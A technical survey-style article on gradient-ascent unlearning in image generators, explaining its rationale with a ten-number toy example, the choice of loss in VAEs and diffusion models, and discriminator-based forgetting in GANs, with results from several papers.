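# Unlearning by gradient ascent in generative models, and why most of its tests are small

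## What it means to unlearn by raising the loss

Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if part of its training data had never been there. The surest method is to train a new model without those data, but for a large model this takes about as much computation as the original training. Gradient-ascent unlearning takes much less. It adjusts the existing model to raise its loss, the measure of error that training lowers, on the unwanted data. Researchers have tried it on classifiers, language models and image generators, mostly small ones.

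### Training, and training in reverse

A model of this kind is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on an example and low when it does well. The training loss is the average over all the training examples. Its gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter the other way:

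new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

It then repeats this step, often many thousands of times. Each step usually uses a small random batch of examples instead of all of them, hence the name stochastic gradient descent.

Suppose a model has to unlearn some of its training examples. These examples are the forget set, and the rest are the retain set. A model trained from scratch on the retain set alone is called the retrained model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the aim of unlearning as matching the retrained model's behaviour, and *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) does much the same for classifiers. Two retrained models will differ a little, because the starting parameters and the order of the batches vary randomly. Strict definitions therefore compare the distribution of models that unlearning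 could produce with the distribution that retraining could produce.

Plain gradient ascent takes the descent rule, gives it only the forget set, and flips the sign:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × gradient of the loss on the forget set

Mandal and Gottwald (2025) give this update in *UNO*. It starts from the parameters of the finished model, has no term for the retain set, and doesn't specify when to stop.

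Zhang and colleagues give the usual rationale for gradient ascent. Training lowered the loss on the forget set and the retain set together, so raising it again on the forget set should roughly undo that set's share of the training and leave something like the retrained model. This is an intuition, not a theorem, but it holds exactly at the point where training has fully converged. The gradient over all the data is then zero, so the gradients on the two sets are equal and opposite. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) uses this identity for a different method. For plain ascent, it means that the first step uphill on the forget set is also a step downhill on the retain set, which is the direction retraining would take. After that step the two gradients no longer cancel, so later steps have no such guarantee.

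### An example with ten numbers

For example, a toy model with one parameter, θ, fits a single number to ten data points, nine equal to 0 and one equal to 10. The loss on a point x is the squared error, (θ − x)². The mean of the points minimises the average loss, so the model learns θ = 1. If the forget set is the point equal to 10, retraining without it gives θ = 0.

At θ = 1, the slope of the loss on the forgotten point is 2 × (1 − 10) = −18. The loss on each of the nine zeros has a slope of 2, which adds up to 18, so the total slope is zero, as it should be at the end of training. One ascent step of size 0.01 on the forgotten point moves θ to 1 + 0.01 × (−18) = 0.82, which is closer to the right answer, 0.

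The trained model has a loss of 81 on the forgotten point and the retrained model has a loss of 100, so perfect unlearning raises the loss by less than a quarter. A model at θ = −5 has a loss of 225 on that point, but it is five units from the retrained model, while the original was one unit away. A higher loss on the forget set therefore does not by itself mean better unlearning. Nothing in the ascent rule makes it stop at θ = 0, so the same rule that brings a model closer to the target can also carry it past and ruin it.

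### Two goals under one name

Papers on unlearning tend to conflate two goals. Removal of influence means making the model what it would have been without the forget set. Suppression means stopping the model from producing some unwanted output, whatever its parameters still encode. Mandal and Gottwald formalize suppression by requiring that, under a chosen similarity measure, the probability that a generated sample resembles the forget set by more than a threshold δ is at most ε. They add that a model can pass this test while the data remain encoded in it, possibly where an attacker could recover them.

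Removing examples from the training data does not by itself suppress related outputs. When Golatkar and colleagues removed 100 images of one class from a small image classifier's training data and retrained it, the retrained model still classified about four in five of those images correctly, because it had learned the class from the other examples. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case in CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw Mickey Mouse, because some people release their Disney World photographs under those licences.

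Suppressing a model's output for a class doesn't necessarily remove what the model learned about it. One of the methods that Golatkar and colleagues compared deletes a class from the classifier's last layer. The error on that class rises to 100 per cent, as in the retrained model, but every other layer stays the same.

Which goal matters depends on who is asking:

- **Privacy requests** mostly call for removal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and machine-learning researchers often read it as reaching into trained models, though Bogen and colleagues point out that this reading is still in dispute. If the complaint is that a company trained on someone's data without consent, suppressing outputs may be beside the point. Yet privacy law sometimes settles for less. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice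 ruled that Google should hide certain search results from users in the member states, and did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data.
- **Copyright** complaints are often about outputs. American courts ask whether a copy is "substantially similar" to the protected work, and removing the work from the training set does not settle that, as Mickey Mouse shows. Suppression comes closer, but no algorithm computes substantial similarity, and a filter broad enough to catch every infringing picture would also catch parodies that the law allows.
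- **Harmful content** is harder to pin down as a set of examples at all. A developer who wants a language model to be useless for making weapons cannot list every training document that contributed. The usual test, a set of multiple-choice questions called WMDP, checks whether the model's accuracy on hazardous topics falls, with no retrained model in sight.

Two papers from 2026 propose conflicting definitions of "unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would keep the word for the removal of a precisely specified forget set, judged against retraining, and find other names for everything else. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call that task "untraining". They keep "unlearning" for the more ambitious task of using some examples of a concept or behaviour to reach the model that never saw any example of it. If the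 forget set holds a few ordinary pictures of cats and thousands of others remain, untraining may require no change to the model, while unlearning cats would require a large one. The two tasks coincide when the forget set contains every training example of the concept, as in class forgetting, where a whole category is unlearned, such as every image of the digit 1.

Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent as suppression because it acts on the probability of particular outputs and is not guaranteed to match a retrained model. This seems right as a statement about guarantees, but ascent can still achieve removal. In the ten-number example, it moves the model directly toward the retrained one, and a small enough step size will bring it as close as one likes. However, the procedure gives the developer no way to know when the model has reached that point.

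### Where the method came from

Later papers commonly trace gradient ascent to three works on classifiers, and the credit is looser than the citations suggest.

The earliest is the paper by Golatkar and colleagues, which proposes adding carefully shaped noise to the parameters and uses ascent only as a baseline. It calls this baseline "Negative Gradient", which later authors shortened to NegGrad. According to the main text, the model is fine-tuned on the full training set with the gradient reversed for the forget samples, so it also keeps training on the retained data. According to the caption to the results, however, it is fine-tuned on the forget set alone, which is plain gradient ascent. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the baseline closely matched retraining when the task was to forget a whole class. But when the task was to forget 100 images of a class, its error on those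 images stayed at zero, compared with 19.3 per cent for the retrained model.

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, did something else. During training the developer stores the change that each batch made to the parameters, together with a record of which examples were in the batch. When a deletion request arrives, the developer subtracts the stored changes of every batch that contained the data in question. This involves no new gradient, and it also discards whatever the model learned from the other examples in those batches. The authors are frank that the result is not a retrained model. Train on three batches in turn, then subtract the second batch's change: the third batch's change is still there, and the model computed it from parameters that the second batch had already shifted. (Their paper has another method, confusingly called just "Unlearning", which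 gives the sensitive examples random wrong labels and trains a little more.)

Several later authors, including Yoon and colleagues, cite *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) for gradient ascent, but its method is narrower. Thudi and colleagues expand the sequence of training steps around the initial parameters and find that the final parameters approximately equal the initial ones minus a plain sum of gradients, plus a correction built from second derivatives. Each example enters the plain sum once per pass through the data, so to unlearn an example they add back its gradient, multiplied by the step size and the number of passes and divided by the batch size. This method, which they call single gradient unlearning, needs no stored updates. It takes one step, and the training history fixes the length of that step in advance, so there is no need to decide when to stop. The theory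 takes the gradient at the initial parameters, but the experiments take it at the final ones. The method leaves the correction term unchanged because removing one example's contribution from it could take as much computation as training itself.

Repeated ascent on the forget set, which is what most papers on generative models now mean by gradient ascent unlearning, is therefore closest to the baseline in Golatkar and colleagues. It was introduced as a method for others to outperform.

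### Three kinds of image generator

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, with a little randomness added, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. The training loss penalises poor reconstructions and codes that stray from a standard bell-curve distribution. The second penalty makes the model a generator, because one can draw a random code from the bell curve and decode it into a new image.

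A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives real and generated images and learns to tell them apart, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator doesn't have to reproduce any particular training image, so it has no loss for any individual example.

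To train a diffusion model, the developer adds a random amount of noise to an image, and the network predicts the noise that was added. The loss is typically the squared error of that prediction. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise it predicts. Text-to-image diffusion models also take a written prompt as input.

### Data sets and measures

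Four collections of images turn up again and again.

| Collection | Contents | Number of images | Size of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 10 classes | 60,000 training, 10,000 test | 28 × 28, grey |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | 32 × 32, colour |
| CelebA | faces of celebrities, with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as eyeglasses | about 200,000 | 178 × 218, colour, usually shrunk |
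| ImageNet-1K | photographs, 1,000 classes | about 1.28 million training, 50,000 validation | varies, colour |

The images in the table range in size from 784 numbers for an MNIST digit to nearly 200,000 for an ImageNet photograph scaled to 256 × 256 pixels.

Researchers usually test whether a generator still produces a forgotten class by counting how many of its images belong to that class. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Surgery for One-shot Unlearning on Generative Model*, trained a VAE on the MNIST digits 1, 3 and 8 and tried to make it forget the 1s. They generated 10,000 images from the VAE and sorted them with a separate classifier that was more than 95 per cent accurate. The share assigned to the forgotten class is the forget ratio (they call it the feature ratio). Before any unlearning it was 34.3 per cent, about the third expected from three digits. After unlearning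 it should fall to nearly zero, though perhaps not all the way, since an imperfect classifier will mistake some 3s and 8s for 1s.

The forget ratio is meaningful only while the generator still produces recognisable images, because a classifier assigns a class even to noise. In Bae and colleagues' CelebA experiment, plain gradient ascent made the model generate noisy images, and they did not report the forget ratio for that run.

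Hence the need for a measure of quality, and the usual one is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A network trained to recognise photographs, called Inception, converts each real and each generated image into a list of features. One then computes the mean and the covariance of the features (how they vary together) for the real images, m₁ and C₁, and for the generated ones, m₂ and C₂. The distance is

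FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better, and identical statistics give zero. Scores from different set-ups do not compare: the original models of Bae and colleagues scored 0.03 on MNIST and 29.8 on CelebA. The choice of real images matters as well. If they include the forgotten class, a model that has correctly stopped drawing 1s pays a penalty for the missing 1s, and its FID goes up even though every digit it still draws is as good as before.

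## Choosing the loss to raise in autoencoders and diffusion models

Gradient ascent on the forget set raises the loss that training lowered, and each kind of image generator has its own loss. The choice of which loss to raise matters most in a VAE, because its usual loss can rise a lot while the model keeps generating the same images.

### The loss on a single image

The simplest case is a plain autoencoder. It has an encoder f and a decoder g, like a VAE, but adds no randomness to the code. Its loss on an image x is the reconstruction error, usually the squared difference between the image and the decoder's output, summed over the pixels:

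loss(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

A VAE's loss also has the penalty on codes that stray from the bell curve. Together the two terms are the negative of the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

−ELBO(x) = E[−log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the distribution of codes z that the encoder assigns to x, p(x | z) is the probability of x under the decoder given the code z, and p(z) is the bell curve. E is an average over codes drawn from q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The first term is a reconstruction error, which is again the squared error, up to constants, if the decoder outputs the centre of a Gaussian of fixed width. The KL term is the penalty on stray codes.

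For a diffusion model, the noisy image is x_t = γ_t a + σ_t e, where a is the clean image, e is the noise and the step t sets the two amounts. With ε as the network's prediction of e, the loss is an average over many draws of the noise and the step:

loss(a) = E‖ε(x_t, t) − e‖²

Squared error has a minimum of zero but no maximum, because a prediction can always be further from its target. *BEND* (Leghettas and Püschel, 2026) therefore describes the objective of ascent on the diffusion loss as "unbounded below", since ascent minimises the negative of the loss, which has no minimum. The slope of a squared error also grows with the error, so the steps of ascent get larger, whereas the steps of ordinary training shrink near the minimum. In the ten-number example, each ascent step of size 0.01 multiplies the distance between θ and the forgotten point by 1.02. After 100 steps, θ is about −55 and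 the loss on that point has risen from 81 to about 4,250.

Diffusion models at least have a rough reference point for the loss. The noise added to an MNIST digit has 784 components, each with a variance of 1, so a network that always predicted zero noise would have an average loss of 784. If the loss rises above 784, the network's predictions are worse on average than always predicting zero.

Many image decoders end with a function that squeezes each pixel into a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. This limits the squared error, to 1 per pixel in that case. The log-probability losses that MNIST models often use instead still have no upper limit, since −log p goes to infinity as p goes to zero.

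### Why lowering the ELBO may not make a VAE forget

The ELBO is a substitute for the quantity that VAE training is really meant to raise, the log-likelihood log p(x). This is the log of the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the model generates x from a code drawn at random from the bell curve. Computing it exactly would require an average over every possible code. Bergamin, Carraro and colleagues (2022), in *Novel Applications for VAE-based Anomaly Detection Systems*, give the identity that connects the two, which rearranges to:

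log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

The true posterior p(z | x) gives the probability, under the decoder, that each code z produced x. The encoder's q approximates this posterior, and the KL divergence here measures how much the two differ. This divergence is never negative, so the ELBO is never higher than the log-likelihood.

A high ELBO therefore guarantees a log-likelihood at least as high, which is why training on it works. But lowering the ELBO by ascent doesn't necessarily lower the log-likelihood, because the gap between them can widen instead. Suppose a VAE gives a handwritten zero a log-likelihood of −90 and an ELBO of −95, a gap of 5. If ascent widens the gap to 105 without changing the log-likelihood, the ELBO falls to −195. The loss has more than doubled, from 95 to 195, but the model is exactly as likely to generate that zero as before.

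This can happen easily because the log-likelihood and the generated images depend only on the decoder and the bell curve, not on the encoder. If ascent moves the encoder's mean for a single number in the code from 0 to about 14, the KL term in the loss goes up by 100 (half the square of the shift, at a variance of 1). Random draws from the bell curve still land where they did before, practically never that far out, and the decoder still turns some of them into zeros.

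Heng and Soh (2023) had a similar problem in *Selective Amnesia* when they tried to make a VAE forget the MNIST zeros. Their model was a conditional VAE, which takes the label of the wanted digit as an extra input. Their objective lowered the ELBO on zeros, but unlike plain gradient ascent, it also penalized changes to the parameters that mattered most to the original model and included a replay term, which kept training the model on images of the other digits that it had generated beforehand. The VAE still generated zeros when given the label 0, and its images of the other digits became much worse.

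Their evidence is a set of sample images, which cannot show whether the gap widened. A wider gap would explain why the zeros survived, but not the damage to the other digits. One possible cause of that damage is that the ascent term can grow without limit and may come to outweigh the replay term, which is bounded. The ascent term seems to be at fault, because when Heng and Soh replaced it with ordinary training that paired the label 0 with random noise, and kept the rest of the objective, the model stopped drawing zeros and still drew the other digits.

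In principle, one could avoid the problem by pushing down an upper bound on the log-likelihood instead. Daniel, Kurutach and Tamar (2019), in *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, did this to train VAEs that give normal data a high likelihood and known outliers a low one. For the outliers they used a bound called CUBO, here in its second-order form:

log p(x) ≤ ½ log E[(p(x | z) p(z) / q(z | x))²]

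If this bound falls far enough, the log-likelihood must fall too. In practice, the average must be estimated from a few sampled codes. The resulting estimate of the bound tends to be too low, so it may not be an upper bound. Daniel and colleagues therefore minimised the exponential of twice the bound, which can be estimated from samples without bias, though still with noise.

### Early experiments on autoencoders

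Researchers in anomaly detection were raising the reconstruction error on unwanted examples several years before anyone used ascent for unlearning in a VAE. Their detectors flag an input as abnormal if an autoencoder trained on normal data reconstructs it badly. But autoencoders often reconstruct abnormal inputs well. In *Limiting the Reconstruction Capability of Generative Neural Network using Negative Learning*, Munawar, Vinayavekhin and De Magistris (2017) trained an autoencoder on MNIST without any 3s or 5s, and it still reconstructed 3s and 5s fairly accurately.

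Munawar and colleagues called their remedy negative learning. It alternates positive passes, which lower the error on wanted images, with negative passes, which raise it on unwanted ones. In the MNIST experiment, they trained the network with contrastive divergence, an approximate learning rule, and reversed its sign for the negative passes. Afterwards the network turned 3s and 5s into the nearest wanted digits but still reconstructed 8s and 6s correctly, even though they share many strokes with 3s and 5s. Munawar and colleagues did not cap the loss and relied on balancing the two kinds of pass. With 1,000 unwanted images and roughly 50,000 wanted ones, they ran five negative passes for every positive one.

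Unlearning researchers would call the autoencoder trained without 3s and 5s the retrained model, and its reconstruction error on those digits is low. Negative learning is designed to raise the error well above that level, so it is a suppression method.

In *Deep Visual Anomaly detection with Negative Learning*, Lee, Astrid and colleagues (2021) applied negative learning to MNIST, treating each digit in turn as abnormal. They scored the detector by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the average rose from 0.49 to 0.99. But the network still reconstructed the abnormal digits quite well, with the pixels inverted. This makes sense because their decoder limits its outputs to between −1 and 1, and within that range the image with the largest squared error from a black-and-white digit is its negative. The near-maximum error is all a detector needs, but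 the method fails as forgetting because anyone can still read the digit.

Other researchers put a limit on the loss. *Autoencoding Binary Classifiers for Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) treats the autoencoder as part of a classifier, and this gives an unwanted example with reconstruction error L a penalty of

−log(1 − e^(−L))

The penalty is 2.35 at an error of 0.1, 0.46 at an error of 1 and less than 0.01 at an error of 5, so making an already bad reconstruction worse barely lowers it. Lee and colleagues tried a similar loss that levels off and got an average AUC of 0.892, against 0.890 without it, over eight training runs each. The difference may be small because their decoder's limited output range already capped the squared error.

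Of these methods, the closest to present-day unlearning is the one Du, Chen and colleagues described in *Lifelong Anomaly Detection Through Unlearning* (2019). They started from a finished detector and took ascent steps on events it had wrongly accepted as normal. These events were not necessarily in the training data, so the aim was to correct mistakes rather than remove influence. They warned that the loss could "explode" until the model treated everything as abnormal, so they capped it at about twice the detector's threshold, cut the step size to about 1 per cent of the training step size, and stopped as soon as the loss passed the cap. On file-system logs, where the detector was a sequence model and not an autoencoder, the full method missed up to 76.6 per cent fewer anomalies.

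Battikh and Lenskiy (2021), in *Latent-Insensitive Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection*, trained an autoencoder in the ordinary way, then froze everything except the layer that produces the code. They trained that layer further to keep the error low on normal images and bring it to a chosen high value on unwanted ones. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average AUC from 0.57 to 0.81 when the unwanted examples came from other CIFAR-10 classes. The method worked poorly when the two kinds of image were alike. With cars as the normal class, the average AUC was 0.47 when the unwanted class was trucks and 0.85 when it was dogs.

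| Work | Data | Parameters that the unwanted examples change | Limit on their loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munawar and colleagues | MNIST; patches of road, with CIFAR-10 images as the unwanted examples | encoder and decoder | none |
| Du and colleagues | file-system logs, Yahoo network traffic, credit card payments | the whole model | cap at about twice the detection threshold |
| Daniel and colleagues | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10, cats and dogs, medical and other tables | encoder only | levels off, because the exponential cannot go below zero |
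| Lee and colleagues | MNIST; people filmed in a lobby | encoder and decoder | none, then a loss that levels off |
| Battikh and Lenskiy | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 | the code layer only | a chosen target value |
| Bergamin and colleagues | two-dimensional toy data, MNIST | encoder and decoder | levels off, at an adjustable rate |

Nearly all of this work measured how well a model detects or reconstructs a given input. A generator needs a different test, which is whether it stops producing the unwanted images from random codes.

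### Which parameters to update, and which term to raise

Bergamin and colleagues did count generated images. For unwanted examples, their VAE raises only the reconstruction term, using the levelling-off penalty above, and goes on lowering the KL term. This stops the encoder from raising the loss just by sending the unwanted digits to codes far outside the bell curve. In separate trials, they chose 1, 7 and 8 as the unwanted digit. Each time, they labelled a fifth of that digit's images as unwanted and left the rest in the ordinary training data. An ordinary VAE produced the unwanted digit in 8.31 per cent of its samples, roughly the digit's share of the ordinary data, while theirs produced it in 0.14 per cent.

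However, they trained the model this way from the start, so its decoder never reliably learned to draw the digit. In a finished VAE, the decoder can already draw it, and the encoder can raise the reconstruction error without changing that. For example, the encoder can assign the zeros to codes that the decoder turns into 6s. This produces a large error, but the codes that produce zeros still do so. Raising the reconstruction term alone therefore stops the encoder from raising the loss through the KL term, but not from raising it by assigning images to the wrong codes. Bae and colleagues used this approach in their gradient ascent baseline, which maximises the reconstruction loss on the forget set and leaves out the KL term.

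Daniel and colleagues found that their detector performed better and trained more stably when the outlier loss updated only the encoder, at least when they estimated the bound from few samples. They explain that a loss that rewards bad reconstruction gives the decoder no useful information about what to draw instead, and can worsen reconstructions of normal data, which use the same decoder. Their published comparison supports this less than it appears to, because freezing the decoder raised the AUC on CIFAR-10 only from 73.9 to 74.5 per cent, and the test used a second method of theirs, which assigns outliers to a different Gaussian and doesn't raise any loss.

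This advice does not carry over to unlearning. Daniel and colleagues score each input by its ELBO, so a detector can succeed by making the encoder worse on outliers. Unlearning in a generator cannot succeed this way, because changing only the encoder of a trained VAE by ascent leaves the log-likelihood of every image and everything the model generates unchanged.

Updating only the decoder seems more sensible for a VAE. The encoder then keeps mapping zeros to the codes that produce them, and each ascent step makes the decoder worse at generating zeros from those codes. This doesn't guarantee unlearning, because the decoder could in principle learn to generate zeros from other codes, although the ascent rule doesn't push it to. None of the experiments above tested this on a fully trained VAE. Updating only the decoder also wouldn't protect the other digits, which depend on the same decoder.

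A standard diffusion model doesn't require this choice. It adds noise where an autoencoder would use an encoder, and that step has no parameters, so ascent can only change the network that generates the images. The theoretical objection still applies, because the diffusion loss is a reweighted form of a bound on the likelihood, so a higher loss doesn't guarantee a lower likelihood.

What remains open in a diffusion model is the form of the loss. Leghettas and Püschel point out that squared error is only one of many valid choices. A loss is valid in their sense if minimising it, one example at a time, also minimises the true training objective, and this holds exactly for the family called Bregman divergences. Each member comes from a strictly convex function Φ:

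D(u, v) = Φ(u) − Φ(v) − ⟨∇Φ(v), u − v⟩

Here u is the true noise, v is the predicted noise, and D is the height of Φ at u above its tangent at v. If Φ is half the squared length of a vector, D is half the squared error. Every choice of Φ has the same optimum, so the choice matters less in a long training run. But the gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the second derivatives of Φ, so Φ determines which parts of the error change fastest, such as coarse shapes or fine texture. An unlearning run is short and stops far from any optimum, so the order of those changes affects the final model. *BEND* searches for a suitable Φ but uses it to steer the model toward other images rather than for ascent. Plain ascent has no optimum for the different losses to share, so the choice of Φ would affect the result however long the run.

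## Applying the method to GANs

Plain gradient ascent needs a loss for each image in the forget set. VAEs and diffusion models have such a loss, but a GAN's generator does not, so applying ascent to a GAN first requires a way to use the forget images in its training.

### Two ways to lower the discriminator's score

The two networks of a GAN share one objective, which training the discriminator D raises and training the generator G lowers:

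E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a training image, z is the random code that the generator turns into an image, and D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. Training images appear only in the first term and the generator only in the second, so the generator gets information about the training images only through the discriminator's gradient, which gives the direction in which to change a generated image to make it look more real.

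The forget images can therefore enter training only through the discriminator, and the generator must then train against the changed discriminator. Changing only the discriminator does not affect the generated images, just as changing only the encoder of a VAE does not affect the images it generates.

One option is to reverse the sign of the first term on the forget set, so that training lowers log D(x) there instead of raising it. This is as close as a GAN comes to plain gradient ascent. Another option is to label the forget images as fake, so that training raises log(1 − D(x)). Both push D(x) toward zero, but with gradients of very different sizes. The discriminator computes a score s (the logit) and converts it into a probability, D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The gradient with respect to s has size 1 − D with the reversed term and D with the fake label.

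| Score | D(x) | Gradient size, reversed term | Gradient size, fake label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

The reversed term therefore pushes hardest on images that the discriminator already rejects. At a score of −4, its push is about 55 times as strong as the fake label's, and it continues however low the score falls, because log D(x) has no lower limit.

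In theory, a fully trained GAN has D = 0.5 everywhere, and the two options then give the same first step. The usual rationale for ascent also holds there, at least for the discriminator, because its gradients on the retain set, the forget set and the generated images add up to zero. Reversing the forget set's term therefore moves the discriminator in the direction that training without the forget set would take. The two options differ only later, as the score falls.

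A very low score can even be counterproductive. Under the objective above, the gradient that reaches the generator through its image's score has size D, so when the discriminator firmly rejects a 7, the generator gets almost no gradient to make it draw something else. Many GANs avoid this by training the generator to minimize −log D(G(z)) instead.

A GAN can also unlearn a class without a forget term. Suppose a developer deletes every real 7 from the training data and continues training. The generator still draws 7s at first, the discriminator learns to label them as fake, and there are no longer any real 7s to offset this. Researchers should judge a forget term by how much unlearning it adds beyond this.

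### Labelling the forget set as fake

Kong and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, labeled the forget images as fake. Their algorithm starts from a trained GAN and continues to train both networks. Training images outside the forget set count as real, and the fakes are a mixture of generated images and forget images. The discriminator is trained toward softened targets, such as 0.9 for real images and 0.1 for fakes. With a target of 0.1, the gradient on a forget image's score is D − 0.1, so once D drops below 0.1, the push reverses and raises the score back to about −2.2. Kong and Chaudhuri prove that at the optimum the generator reproduces the data distribution with the unwanted region removed.

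They call this redaction and contrast it with deletion, their word for removing influence. In their example, the model is a bell curve fitted to data that follow a standard bell curve, and the unwanted region is everything at least 1.5 standard deviations from the centre. Deleting the samples in that region and refitting gives a narrower curve. But even with unlimited data, the new curve would put about 4 per cent of its samples in the unwanted region, down from 13 per cent.

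Kong and Chaudhuri tested redaction on DCGANs, a small, early kind of GAN, and measured the forget ratio on 50,000 generated images. When they redacted zeros from MNIST, the forget ratio fell from 11 per cent to 0.008 per cent. When they redacted aeroplanes, it fell from 13 to 0.75 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 6.2 to 0.09 per cent on STL-10, a set of 96 × 96 photographs. Redaction took 8 to 40 passes through the data, compared with 200 for the original training. The generators were mediocre before redaction (the FID on CIFAR-10 was 36.2), so these tests provide little evidence about whether the method preserves high image quality.

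The results also show that redaction can suppress a class better than retraining does, so a redacted GAN may not closely match a retrained one. For CIFAR-10, Kong and Chaudhuri trained new GANs after deleting the training images that correlated with the unwanted class. When that class was frogs, a classifier still labelled 5.8 per cent of the new GAN's images as frogs, against 0.8 per cent after redaction.

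### A fixed score and a replacement image

The target for the discriminator is hard to choose. For a classifier, the natural target is its behaviour on test images, which were not in its training data. In *Generative Adversarial Networks Unlearning*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found this of little use for StyleGAN2, a much stronger kind of GAN. On MNIST, its discriminator separated training images from generated ones well (AUC 0.94) but gave training and test images almost the same scores (AUC 0.56). The paper therefore uses a constant target of 0.1.

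Their method, cascaded unlearning, begins by finding a code for each forget image that the generator turns into roughly that image. It then alternates between unlearning and ordinary learning:

- **Unlearning:** The discriminator minimises (D(x) − 0.1)² on the forget images. The generator learns to turn each forget image's code into a replacement image. For a whole class, this is either the average image of that class or the average image of the most similar other class.
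- **Learning:** The GAN trains on an equal number of retained images. If the developer has none, images from the original generator take their place, and the original discriminator's scores serve as a guide.

The squared error has a minimum at the target, so this is not ascent. However, Sun and colleagues also tried a target of −1, which gives some idea of what a harder push does. After they removed 64 images from the CIFAR-10 model, with retained images available, the FID on the retained data rose from 5.35 to 7.80 with the target at 0.1 and to 27.16 with the target at −1. (As −1 cannot be a probability, the targets must be raw scores. By the usual conversion, a score of 0.1 means a 52 per cent chance of being real, so the "fake label" is closer to undecided than to fake.)

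Sun and colleagues tested class forgetting on class 7, the digit 7 in MNIST and horses in CIFAR-10. They counted the class as forgotten once the FID between its generated and real images exceeded 150. This FID rose from about 6.4 to between 155 and 183 on MNIST, and from 12.5 to between 150 and 156 on CIFAR-10. The FID on the other classes went from about 3.5 to between 2.0 and 8.9 on MNIST, and from 5.6 to between 9.7 and 13.8 on CIFAR-10.

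The scores above 150 are weak evidence of forgetting, because unlearning continued until the score passed that threshold. A generator that outputs noise when asked for a 7 would pass it, as would one that has collapsed altogether, although the FID on the other classes would reveal the collapse.

A generator that draws the same clean 7 every time might pass too. Its images don't vary, so C₂ in the FID formula is zero and the distance becomes ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁), where the second term penalizes the generator for all the variety of the real 7s. This is a realistic worry because one of the two replacements is the average image of the forgotten class. The published samples of the forgotten classes look degraded, but the 150 has no baseline. Sun and colleagues did not report the retrained model's FID on the forgotten class because they regard retraining as perfect unlearning by definition.

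They also removed 64, 256 or 1,024 single images, chosen at random. Here the criterion was an AUC above 0.8 between the discriminator's scores for retained and forgotten images. These are the results with retained images available and the average image as the replacement:

| Data | Images removed | AUC after unlearning | FID on retained data, before and after | FID of the retrained model | Speed-up over retraining |
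|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64 | 0.86 | 3.30 → 3.43 | 3.28 | 185 times |
| MNIST | 256 | 0.86 | 3.26 → 2.34 | 2.22 | 35 times |
| MNIST | 1,024 | 0.83 | 3.31 → 4.64 | 1.60 | 5 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 0.99 | 5.35 → 7.84 | 5.54 | 284 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 0.99 | 5.52 → 8.98 | 5.50 | 91 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 1.00 | 5.48 → 9.51 | 7.11 | 5 times |
| FFHQ (faces, 256 × 256) | 64 | 0.61 | 12.42 → 21.76 | not reported | not reported |
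| FFHQ | 256 | 0.59 | 12.43 → 13.70 | not reported | not reported |
| FFHQ | 1,024 | 0.61 | 12.42 → 16.61 | not reported | not reported |

The method works on the two small data sets and fails on FFHQ by the paper's criterion, but that criterion seems wrong. A discriminator retrained without the forgotten images would score them like test images, which implies an AUC of about 0.56 on MNIST. On FFHQ, the original discriminator separated the images to be forgotten from test images with an AUC of 0.58 to 0.69, so the runs counted as failures, at about 0.6, are probably the closest to retraining.

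Pushing the scores too low can also expose the forgotten images. On MNIST, they scored lower than test images in 77 to 85 per cent of pairs, so someone with access to the discriminator could often pick them out. Sun and colleagues count this result as protection against membership inference (working out whether an image was in the training data), because they accept any AUC around or below 0.5. The tests also cover only the discriminator, which isn't needed to generate images, so they do not show whether the generator lost anything it had learned from the forgotten images.

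### Changing the generator directly

Moon, Cho and Kim (2024), in *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs*, do not use the discriminator. They want to remove a feature, such as glasses, while keeping the rest of the image. A user marks the generated images that show the feature. Subtracting the average code of the other images from the average code of the marked ones gives a direction in the space of codes. If a random code lies past a threshold in this direction, the method shifts it back to the threshold, feeds it to the original generator, and trains the new generator to produce the resulting image from the unshifted code. For all other codes, the new generator learns to copy the original. The method uses ordinary gradient descent toward a target image, without gradient ascent on any loss.

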